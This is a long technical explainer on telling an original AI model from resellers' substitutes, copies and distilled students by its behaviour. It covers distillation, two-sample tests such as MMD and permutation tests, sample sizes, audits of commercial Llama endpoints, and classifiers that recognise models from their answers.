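# Telling an original AI model from an imitation by its behaviour

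## Originals, copies and imitations: what a behavioural test has to decide

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of writing, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern how it responds to any input. Customers of a commercial model rarely see its weights. They send questions to a company's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), and read the replies. Behavioural identification means trying to work out from the replies alone which model wrote them and whether that model was derived from another. The *original* is the model that a seller claims to be offering, or whose outputs a rival may have copied. An *imitator* is any other system that passes for the original or was trained to resemble it.

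Customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for, and scientists want to know which model their results describe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models in the code of 187 academic papers. Neither the researchers nor their readers could verify which model had produced the results. The worry is *substitution*, where a provider serves a different model from the one it promised.

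Model owners worry about copying. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, cite Anthropic's public allegation that other developers had trained models on Claude's answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), who include a researcher at OpenAI, also want behavioural tests for accountability, since developers often keep their training methods secret (*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*). The link to regulators is less direct. Zhang and colleagues compare selling one model under another's name to the unsupported claims about AI capabilities that already concern regulators.

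### Why one answer settles so little

A language model does not keep a stored reply to each question. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, which Huang and colleagues write as

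$$p(x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Because a model samples its answers at random, it can answer the same question differently each time. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) put eight questions, three times each, to two versions of the Chinese model GLM. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the three answers differed. A tester who compares two transcripts word for word will therefore find differences even when both come from the same model.

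The frequency of each answer stays comparatively stable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, therefore treat a model as a probability distribution $P(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$ for each input $x$. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked Google's open model Gemma for a random digit in fresh conversations, and it answered 3 in 94 percent of cases. At that rate, Gemma would give three 3s in a row about 83 percent of the time, compared with once in a thousand attempts for a model that chose digits evenly. Such biases are systematic and differ between models, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers alone to identify models.

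The weights alone do not fix the distribution. Tian found that late in a long conversation, Gemma's most common digit became 7, at 77 percent. Providers' choices also affect the distribution, and those that *API-TAIL* (2026) lists include the temperature (a setting that makes the draw more or less varied), penalties on repetition and default instructions that the customer never sees. An honest provider may change any of these. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that a provider can regard itself as serving one model throughout while its routine operations break the link between the name and the behaviour that a tester wants to verify. Someone therefore has to decide which changes the name allows before anyone tests for "the same model".

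### Four kinds of imitator

The simplest imitator is a *relay*, which has no model of its own. It secretly forwards each question to the original and returns the answer under its own name. In 2024 users suspected the API for a model named Reflection 70B of doing this, partly because some of its replies seemed to refer to Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*, Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive AI, which hosted the service, granted that some of the odd behaviour was reproducible but denied any use of Claude. The suspicion remains unproven. If a relay forwards everything unaltered, comparing its answers with the original's will not reveal a difference, because both come from the same model.

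A *modified copy* starts from the original's own weights, which its maker then changes through further training, merging with another model's weights, or compression. One example is Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed the connection. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership. By contrast, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, mention a group of Stanford students who plagiarised the open model MiniCPM. A test of the models' answers might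 connect either copy to its source, but it could not show whether the copying was authorised.

A *student* is trained on the original's answers and need not contain any of its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek has openly made several such models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 training samples with its reasoning model R1 and used them to train existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

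Another kind is the *unrelated model in disguise*. The simplest disguise is an instruction to claim another identity. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama and then asked them who they were. The models usually gave the false name, though a few replies contradicted it. Names are poor evidence even when nobody intends to deceive, since a DeepSeek model in Tian's experiments called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of fresh conversations. A more ambitious maker trains the model to match the original's answers as closely as possible, which produces a *clone*. A clone that learned from the original's answers is also a student, so a system can belong to more than one kind.

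### How distillation works

The technique behind a student has the name *distillation*, which comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to move what a large network, the teacher, had learned into a smaller and cheaper one. Their observation was that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW still gives some tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the teacher groups things. So they trained the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities as well as the correct label. To make the small probabilities count, they computed the list as

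$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for category $i$ and a higher temperature $T$ flattens the result. On a standard test of handwritten digits the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the teacher. In a further experiment they removed every 3 from the student's training material. Once they had adjusted a single number in the student to correct its reluctance to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

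Developers usually distil a language model from the teacher's text, since outsiders can collect that but seldom see the teacher's full list of probabilities. In the version Rawat and colleagues study, a developer sends the teacher $T$ a set of prompts $x_i$, records the replies $y_i = T(x_i)$, and trains a base model $S_0$ on the pairs to obtain the student $S$. The digit experiment suggests that a teacher's habits may carry over to its student even on material left out of the training, but Huang and colleagues expect them to be weaker and less stable on tasks unrelated to the training.

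### Three questions that get confused

Someone who asks whether a suspect model is really the original may be asking whether it is the same model, whether its maker started from the original's weights, or whether its maker trained it on the original's outputs.

| System under test | Same model? | Same starting weights? | Trained on the original's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Yes, whenever it forwards the question | Yes, because the original answers | No training needed |
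| Modified copy | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Student | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Unrelated model in disguise | No | No | Only if the disguise required it |

A model can be a modified copy of one model and an imitation of another. DeepSeek made such a model by training a Qwen model on R1's answers. The result is a modified copy of the original Qwen model, but it also learned from the outputs of R1, which had different starting weights. A test for shared weights should point to Qwen and a test for distillation should point to R1, and both results would be correct.

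The literature does not always distinguish copies from imitations. Shao and colleagues call a model "derived from" another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's weights. Huang and colleagues count both modification and distillation as a derivative relationship. R1's student is not a derivative of R1 under the first definition. It would be one under the second if DeepSeek had not authorised it, but DeepSeek had. Whether a paper's accuracy figures are evidence about copying therefore depends on which definition it uses.

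Even a clear question, such as whether a model learned from another model's outputs, may not have a simple answer. DeepSeek reports that it trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It denies adding such material on purpose. If the company's account is accurate, the model did learn from OpenAI's outputs, but not through the deliberate distillation that owners complain about.

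### What the tester has to work with

Testers with the least access see only the text a model returns. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each candidate for the next token. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step and Anthropic returned none. Both situations count as *black-box access*, since the tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. However, some methods described as black-box need more than text. Rawat and colleagues use the term for their method, but a customer who receives only text could not run it because it requires the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses the more helpful term "gray-box" for access to probabilities without weights.

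Live access to the original helps a great deal because the tester can put the same question, after the same conversation, to both the suspect and the original on the same day. Without it, the tester must rely on stored answers, and Gemma's change of favourite digit shows that the original might answer differently in the circumstances of the test.

An earlier version of the suspect model is valuable when testing for distillation. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a suspect may assign high probability to a teacher's answers without having learned from them. Rawat and colleagues therefore ask whether the suspect predicts those answers better than its earlier version does. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that an outsider may not have that version. A tester who mistakenly picks a version that had already learned from the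 teacher can hide the effect of distillation.

Before release, an owner can also put a *planted mark* into the model or its outputs, a deliberate pattern to look for later. Shao and colleagues note that this cannot protect a model already in circulation. For such a model, the tester must look for a *fingerprint*, a pattern in the answers that sets the model apart but that nobody planted for that purpose. Testers who can inspect a suspect's weights have a much easier time. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a significant performance gap between methods with that access and black-box methods.

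### How a test can go wrong

A behavioural test relies on a sample of answers, which can mislead. Suppose a seller claims to offer Gemma, and a tester asks the model for a random digit in 20 new conversations. An input sent to identify a model, like this request, is called a *probe*. The tester starts by assuming that the seller is honest, and declares substitution if 16 or fewer of the 20 answers are 3.

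A *false positive* is a verdict of substitution or copying when there was none. The *significance level* is the highest false-positive rate that the tester agrees in advance to accept, often 5 percent. If the real Gemma answers 3 with probability 0.94, it will produce 16 or fewer 3s in about 3 percent of samples, so accusing the seller at 16 or fewer stays within that limit. Accusing the seller at 17 or fewer would exceed it, because the real Gemma falls that low in about 11 percent of samples. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, a tester who examined 100 honest sellers could still expect to accuse about five of them.

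*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference or a copy that is there, and it depends on how closely the imitator matches the original. The rule has a more than 99 percent chance of detecting a substitute that answers 3 half the time, but only about a 13 percent chance of detecting one that answers 3 in 90 percent of conversations. Finding no difference would therefore be very weak evidence against the closer substitute. With 1,000 conversations and the same significance level, the tester would detect it more than 99 percent of the time.

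These calculations assume fresh conversations. If the tester ran the same 20 probes at the end of long conversations, where the real Gemma picks 7 most often, the rule would wrongly reject an honest seller's model almost every time.

Tests for copying reverse the logic. The tester assumes that two models are unrelated and treats similarity as evidence that the suspect is a copy. But unrelated models can resemble each other because their developers used overlapping training data, or because a question has only one sensible answer. To avoid mistaking this for copying, Huang and colleagues use *reference models*, additional models that provide a baseline for ordinary resemblance.

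## Comparing a suspect's answers with the original's: two-sample tests

The random-digit test of Gemma assumed that the tester already knew how often the real model answers 3. Usually the tester has to learn that too, by asking the original the same question. This gives two sets of answers, both subject to chance. A *two-sample test* is a procedure for deciding whether a single distribution could have produced both.

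The tester chooses the probes, fixes settings such as the temperature and the maximum reply length, and sends every probe to both systems many times in fresh conversations. The tester then computes the distance between the two sets of answers. This distance is rarely zero even when both systems run the same model, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce.

The tester can use a *permutation test* to check whether the distance between the two systems' answers is larger than chance would explain. The tester pools all the answers to a probe, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again. If the two systems behave identically, it doesn't matter which gave which answer, so the shuffled groups should be about as far apart as the real ones. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The *p-value* is the fraction of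 shuffles in which the distance was at least as large as the real one. If it falls below the significance level, the tester concludes that the two systems answer differently.

Suppose the original answers "42" in four conversations out of five and "7" in the other, while the suspect does the reverse. Of the 252 ways to split these ten answers into two groups of five, 52 are at least as lopsided, so the p-value is about 0.21 and the tester has no grounds for an accusation. With the same proportions in 20 conversations each (16 against 4), the p-value drops to about 0.0004.

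### Measuring the distance

When answers are single words, the tester can simply compare how often each word appears. Longer replies are harder, because two samples of paragraphs may not have one paragraph in common even if the same model wrote them all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned to a distance from statistics that also works for text, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Its square is

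$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim P}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\,y\sim Q}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $P$ is the original's distribution of answers to a probe, $Q$ is the suspect's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The function $k$, the *kernel*, measures how alike two answers are. The first term is the average score for two answers from the original, the second is the average for two from the suspect, and the third uses the average for one answer from each. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If they differ, two answers from the same system tend to be more alike than two from different systems, and the distance is positive. The tester estimates each average from the collected answers, without comparing any answer to itself, and then averages the distance over the probes.

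The simplest kernel gives 1 to a pair of identical answers and 0 to any other pair. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares systems by the software tools they choose to use, shows that the formula then reduces to the squared distance between the two sets of answer frequencies. If the original answers "42" 30 percent of the time and the suspect 25 percent, and all other answers count as one, the result is $(0.30-0.25)^2 + (0.70-0.75)^2 = 0.005$. If the suspect answers "42" only 10 percent of the time, the result is 0.08.

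For paragraphs this kernel is useless in small samples, since almost no two answers are identical. Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions at which two answers agree:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{x_i = x'_i\},$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $L$ is the maximum length, and the expression after the summation sign equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they do not. They call this the Hamming kernel. "The cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" agree in three places out of four. An extra word at the beginning of one of them would push everything out of line and leave no matches at all, so the kernel is a crude measure of resemblance.

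The Hamming distance can also miss differences in how parts of an answer vary together. For example, one model might report two coin flips as "heads heads" or "tails tails", half the time each, while another gives all four combinations equally often. Both say "heads" half the time in each position, so the Hamming distance between them is zero even though they behave differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but use the distance because, in their experiments, the changes that providers typically make to a model did show up at individual positions, and the test needed fewer answers than competing tests.

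### How many answers are enough

The number of answers depends above all on how different the two systems are. For a tester who tracks one answer, which the original gives with probability $p_1$ and the suspect with probability $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number needed from each side is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the tester is willing to be wrong. At a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

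If the original gives the answer "42" 30 percent of the time and the suspect gives it 25 percent of the time, the formula yields a sample size of about 1,250 answers from each. If the suspect gives it 10 percent of the time, about 60 answers from each are enough. The gap is squared in the denominator, so the required number of answers rises quickly as the gap shrinks. The tester would need roughly 33,000 answers from each to tell 30 percent from 29 percent.

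A provider can exploit this by sending only some requests to a substitute, even one that doesn't resemble the original. Suppose the original answers "42" 30 percent of the time, the substitute does so 10 percent of the time, and the provider sends a quarter of requests to the substitute. The customer then sees "42" in $0.75 \times 30 + 0.25 \times 10 = 25$ percent of conversations. The test now needs 1,250 answers, compared with 60 if the substitute handled every request.

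Testers are more likely to detect a substitute if they ask several different questions, since a substitute that agrees with the original on one may disagree on another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, spread 250 requests over five multiple-choice questions, compute a p-value for each question, and combine the five so that one very small p-value can be enough to flag a substitution. They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, with one model in each pair posing as the other, and report high detection rates at the 5 percent significance level. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models whose costs they calculated, provided that the tester had already stored the original's answers.

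### Auditing commercial Llama services

Gao and colleagues first measured the power of their test on differences they had created themselves. Each probe asked a model to continue a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia, in one of five languages. They used 25 excerpts at a time and collected an average of ten continuations per excerpt from each model, or about 250 in total. The suspects were altered versions of five open models. Some carried a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Others were *quantized*, meaning their weights were stored with fewer binary digits to make the model cheaper to run. The median power was 77.4 percent.

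Results vary widely around that median. The table gives some of Gao and colleagues' results for quantized copies, including models from a follow-up experiment. The last column shows how often the test rejected the original when they compared it with itself, a rate that should be about 5 percent.

| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected | Original wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
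| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test's false positive rate is where it should be, but its power to detect a change depends on the kind of change. The test rejected the 8-bit copy of Gemma no more often than it rejected Gemma itself, so a customer could not learn from a pass whether the provider had compressed the model in this way. Replacing the model with a different one was far easier to detect. Among 13 models, the researchers could distinguish every pair essentially all the time, except for pairs within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75 percent.

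They then bought answers from 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. An *endpoint* is one provider's service for one model, and these came from nine companies offering four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of those models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. Because many providers routinely run models at 16-bit precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. They also lowered the significance level to 1 percent and repeated each test ten times, requiring a significant difference in at least half the repetitions.

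Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

Gao and colleagues' own experiments show that a change of temperature is easy to detect, so their finding does not necessarily mean that a third of providers were selling the wrong model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the printed examples suggest that the cause may have been a lower temperature. Asked to continue a passage about a book, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and the same year in all three examples, whereas Meta's weights produced something different each time. Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity's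 answers were less varied, and lowering the temperature of the genuine model would have the same effect.

### One word, or one list of numbers

Short answers are a cheaper way to sample a model's habits than paragraphs. In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a colour, a city or the result of a coin flip. Each task was written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations, and most models answered each combination 30 times at ordinary temperature. Collecting all of the responses, about 326,000, cost $34.44.

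When asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53, while GPT-4o mostly gave 42, 37 or 57. Bruckner measured such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for two systems that never give the same answer. The median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

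Bruckner's check accepts a claimed identity if the average divergence falls below a cut-off, rather than calculating a p-value. Lowering the cut-off rejects more genuine models but accepts fewer impostors. With the cut-off set to make the two error rates equal, both were 7.3 percent using all 40 combinations and 10.6 percent using eight, or about 120 one-word answers.

These error rates are optimistic for a real audit because the genuine comparisons used two halves of the same collection of answers, gathered over the same period from the same mix of providers. A customer will usually have to compare one provider's service with another's. When Bruckner did this, the chance that a genuine pair would look more alike than a pair of different models fell from 97 to 88 percent.

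*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from a single request by asking for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in one reply. Its collection has 5,036 replies from 51 models. The paper uses a trained classifier rather than a two-sample test. The classifier learns from labelled replies and then names the most likely of the 51 models. Given one new reply, it was right 92.72 percent of the time. It made 55 mistakes in 756 attempts, and in 37 of them it confused two models from the same developer. With only the first 32 numbers of each reply, accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

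Accuracy rose to 96.06 percent with two replies and 97.12 percent with four, although Meng and colleagues formed these groups by reusing the same 756 test replies in different combinations. The more serious limitation is that the program must pick one of its 51 models, even if the true source is not among them. The researchers also did not control for hidden instructions, temperature or earlier conversation, so it is unclear how well the results would carry over to the unfamiliar provider settings an auditor should expect.

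### Which substitutions go unnoticed

Cai and colleagues considered a provider who wants to save money, and found that compression was the hardest change to catch. When they applied the Hamming version of MMD to 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent and was often close to the 5 percent significance level. Classifiers trained to tell compressed models from the originals did no better than chance. Exam scores also helped little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 78.17 percent and its 8-bit version scored 77.84 percent.

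On larger models, the equality test worked well as long as the provider replaced every answer. When the 8-bit copy supplied only 20 percent of the answers, power fell to about the significance level. Replacing a fifth of the answers shrinks every difference in frequency to a fifth of its size, so by the sample-size formula the tester needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

Cai and colleagues found token probabilities much more sensitive than text to changes in the weights, but the tester needs a provider that returns them and a copy of the original for comparison. The *rank-based uniformity test* also uses a copy of the original. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester takes one reply from the suspect and typically 100 from a local copy of the original. The local copy also ranks the tokens that could have come next, and the tester uses these rankings to score how usual each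 reply's choices were. If the suspect is genuine, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others, so too many replies near either end count against it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection than existing methods, but notes that the need for a local copy restricts the test to models with published weights, which means customers of Claude or GPT cannot use it.

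### Why the genuine model can fail

The customer wants to know whether two systems run the same model, but all these tests check only whether the systems give the same distribution of answers. Several ordinary features of a commercial service can make the distributions differ even when the model is the same.

A provider may add its own instructions before the customer's message. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that the AgentProv researchers found that, with an added prompt, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected honest models 67 percent of the time and the rank-based test 53 percent. Both tests have a nominal limit of 5 percent, but it holds only if both systems receive the same input, and the tester cannot see what the suspect receives. Billing records sometimes reveal an added prompt, because providers charge by the token. Parikh asked several models for today's date through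 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, so someone along the way had probably added a prompt of more than a thousand tokens.

Software wraps each message in a template before the model reads it. The standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date, but Gao and colleagues found that the token counts providers reported matched an older template without the date. They switched their own copy of the model to the older template so that they would be comparing answers to the same prompts.

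**Sampling settings.** A provider may ignore the temperature the customer asked for, or switch a model's reasoning on or off. Miao and colleagues changed such settings while keeping the model the same. Even minor changes led to rejection for some models, while others were less sensitive.

**Hardware and software.** Copies of the same model can give different answers even when told always to choose the most probable token (temperature zero). Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on 100 questions, and the outputs of the commercial services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies. Servers handle requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different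 replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. In December 2025 the monitoring system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier.

A developer can replace the model behind a name without telling anyone. If the tester collected the original's answers a few months ago and the model has changed since, an honest reseller who passes on the new version will fail the test. Leshin and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023.

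Compression falls somewhere between these causes and substitution. A quantized copy is made from the original's weights, and some providers advertise the precision they use. Gao and colleagues accepted 16-bit copies but not 8-bit ones, based on their judgement of which changes a model can undergo and still keep its name.

Collecting more data does not solve these problems. With enough answers, a two-sample test will detect almost any difference that its distance measure captures, however trivial, so an auditor who collects more answers may reject more honest providers. Bruckner's cut-off tolerates small differences, but ten of the 34 comparisons between two providers of the same model still exceeded it, even though only 5 percent of comparisons between different models fall below it. Bruckner says that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the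 result. The typical distance between different models was 0.463, and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure, one of the more striking cases, was only 0.392 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service.

Parikh's audit gives the best idea of how often a difference in distribution comes from a different model. In October 2026, Parikh put 96 one-word questions, four times each, to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, and compared each endpoint's answers with those from other providers of the same model. In a permutation test, 22 endpoints differed from their peers. Parikh then checked which of 94 known models each endpoint's answers most resembled. For 18 of the 22, the closest match was still the model the provider claimed to serve.

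Only one of the remaining four was a clear substitution. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers most like Gemma 4's, while Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 in similarity. The endpoint also identified itself as Gemma 4, and the token counts on the customer's bill matched Gemma 4's way of dividing text into tokens. The name alone would be weak evidence, but the token counts don't depend on how the model identifies itself. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 behaved like the genuine model with reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two, one of which was Mistral's own service for one of its models.

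The choice of reference mattered here too. The two genuine Maverick endpoints were among the 18, quite possibly because Parikh's reference answers included those of the disguised Gemma model. Using a trusted copy of the original as the reference would have avoided this.

Many honest providers that would fail the equality test pass a test that looks for the closest known model, but this second test misses some of the changes the equality test was meant to catch. A compressed copy of Maverick would probably pass, because it would still resemble Maverick more than any of the other 93 models.

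## Classifiers that recognise a model by its habits

Parikh compared an endpoint's answers with those of 94 known models to find the closest match. A *classifier*, like the one Meng and colleagues trained, learns from labelled examples which features of an answer separate one model from another. The tester measures the classifier's accuracy on answers held back from training and, if that is good enough, applies it to answers from an unknown source. With only two candidates, the classifier is a *discriminator*, a procedure that decides which of two sources produced the answers.

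### Accuracy as a distance

If half the held-back answers come from the original and half from a suspect, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent, so a clearly higher score shows that the two differ. The split needs to be even, because if nine answers in ten came from the original, a classifier could score 90 percent by always choosing the original.

The best accuracy that any classifier could reach from a single answer depends on how far apart the two distributions are:

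$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the suspect give answer $y$. In the earlier example, where the original answers "42" 30 percent of the time and the suspect 10 percent, the sum is 0.4 and the limit is 60 percent. A classifier reaches it by attributing every "42" to the original and everything else to the suspect. If it can judge 20 answers from the same source together, the limit rises to 88 percent.

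A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so a score of 50 percent means only that this classifier found no difference. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses accuracy to measure how much models differ, and its results show how much accuracy depends on the classifier. The task was to identify which of four open models wrote each text. The models had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, was right 66.0 percent of the time, and one built on the much newer LLM2vec was right 87.3 percent of the time.

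The researchers also had one Llama model answer under two sampling methods, one of which chooses only from the most likely tokens at each step. The classifier scored 50.0 percent at telling the two sets of answers apart. The methods produce different distributions, but this classifier could not detect the difference from the answers.

### Recognising ordinary answers

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues sent everyday requests from a public collection, rather than special probes, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and held back 1,000 of them for testing. Their classifier started from LLM2vec, which turns a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. They trained it further to predict which of the five models had written each answer. Given one new answer,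 it identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing.

These habits appear across different sets of questions. In a companion experiment with four smaller open models, a classifier trained on the same collection of requests still scored 92.4 percent on answers to requests that real users had sent to chatbots. Asking the models to keep to one short paragraph lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4 percent.

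Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8 percent among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, where guessing would give 25 percent. With only the 14-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions to choose between, it was 63.1 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped a large model for a smaller one from the same family would therefore need to collect many answers or ask better questions.

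### Where the signal lies

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on what was left. The table gives the results for the five commercial models.

| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
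| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Classifiers can recognise a model largely by its word choice. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5 percent accuracy. "Certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. Formatting also helps, since GPT-4o often put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude more often used plain lists.

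But translating the responses into Chinese removes all the original English words, and accuracy barely falls. The models' responses must also differ in content, level of detail and perhaps order. A summary discards most of that detail, which would explain why accuracy drops so far. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. Their results don't quite support that ranking, because classifiers identify the model about nine times in ten from either shuffled words or paraphrases. Word choice and meaning provide overlapping evidence, and either is nearly enough to identify the model.

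The classifiers for rewritten text were also trained on rewritten text. The experiment shows that traces of the source survive paraphrasing, but a classifier trained on ordinary answers might miss them.

### Choosing more revealing questions

Sun and colleagues needed thousands of training answers because everyday requests reveal a model's habits only incidentally. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that reveal more. They wanted a tool for security testers, who often don't know which model runs inside an application such as a customer-service chatbot. The application adds its own instructions and settings, so a good question should get different answers from different models, but much the same answer from the same model whatever the application has added.

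The researchers wrote or generated about 50 candidate probes. Some are questions about the model itself, such as when its training data ends. The answers are often made up, but they differ between models. Others are harmful requests, chosen because models refuse them in characteristic words under almost any instructions. The rest include ethical questions with an obvious answer, such as whether racism is wrong, and greetings that mix several languages. A search program then built up a set of eight probes that worked well together. It included some probes that were weak alone because they separated models that the other probes did not.

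LLMmap turns each probe and its answer into embeddings and feeds all eight pairs to a small neural network, which identifies the model as one of 42. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on answers that each model gave in 75 configurations. These varied the temperature, the hidden instructions and, in about a fifth of cases, the surrounding software, which might add retrieved documents or prompt the model to reason step by step. They tested it on instructions and settings that had not appeared in training. LLMmap identified the right model 95.3 percent of the time with all eight probes, and about 90 percent with only three.

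This is a more realistic test than most in the field, since an auditor seldom knows the hidden instructions either. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3 70B, at about 85 percent. It mostly confused that model with closely related ones such as Smaug, which another company made by training Llama-3 further.

### When the true model is not on the list

Identification is *closed-set* when the tester assumes that the unknown model is one of those in the training data. Like Meng and colleagues' program, a closed-set classifier has to name one of them even if the assumption is false. With equal numbers of training answers from each model, the probability it assigns to model $k$ after reading answer $x$ is, ideally,

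$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p_k(x)}{\sum_j p_j(x)},$$

where $p_k(x)$ is how likely model $k$ is to produce that answer and the sum runs over the models on the list. These probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose an answer comes from an unlisted model, and the only two models on the list would produce it one time in a thousand and one time in ten thousand. The classifier will report 91 percent confidence in the first, although neither fits well. High confidence means only that one listed model fits much better than the rest.

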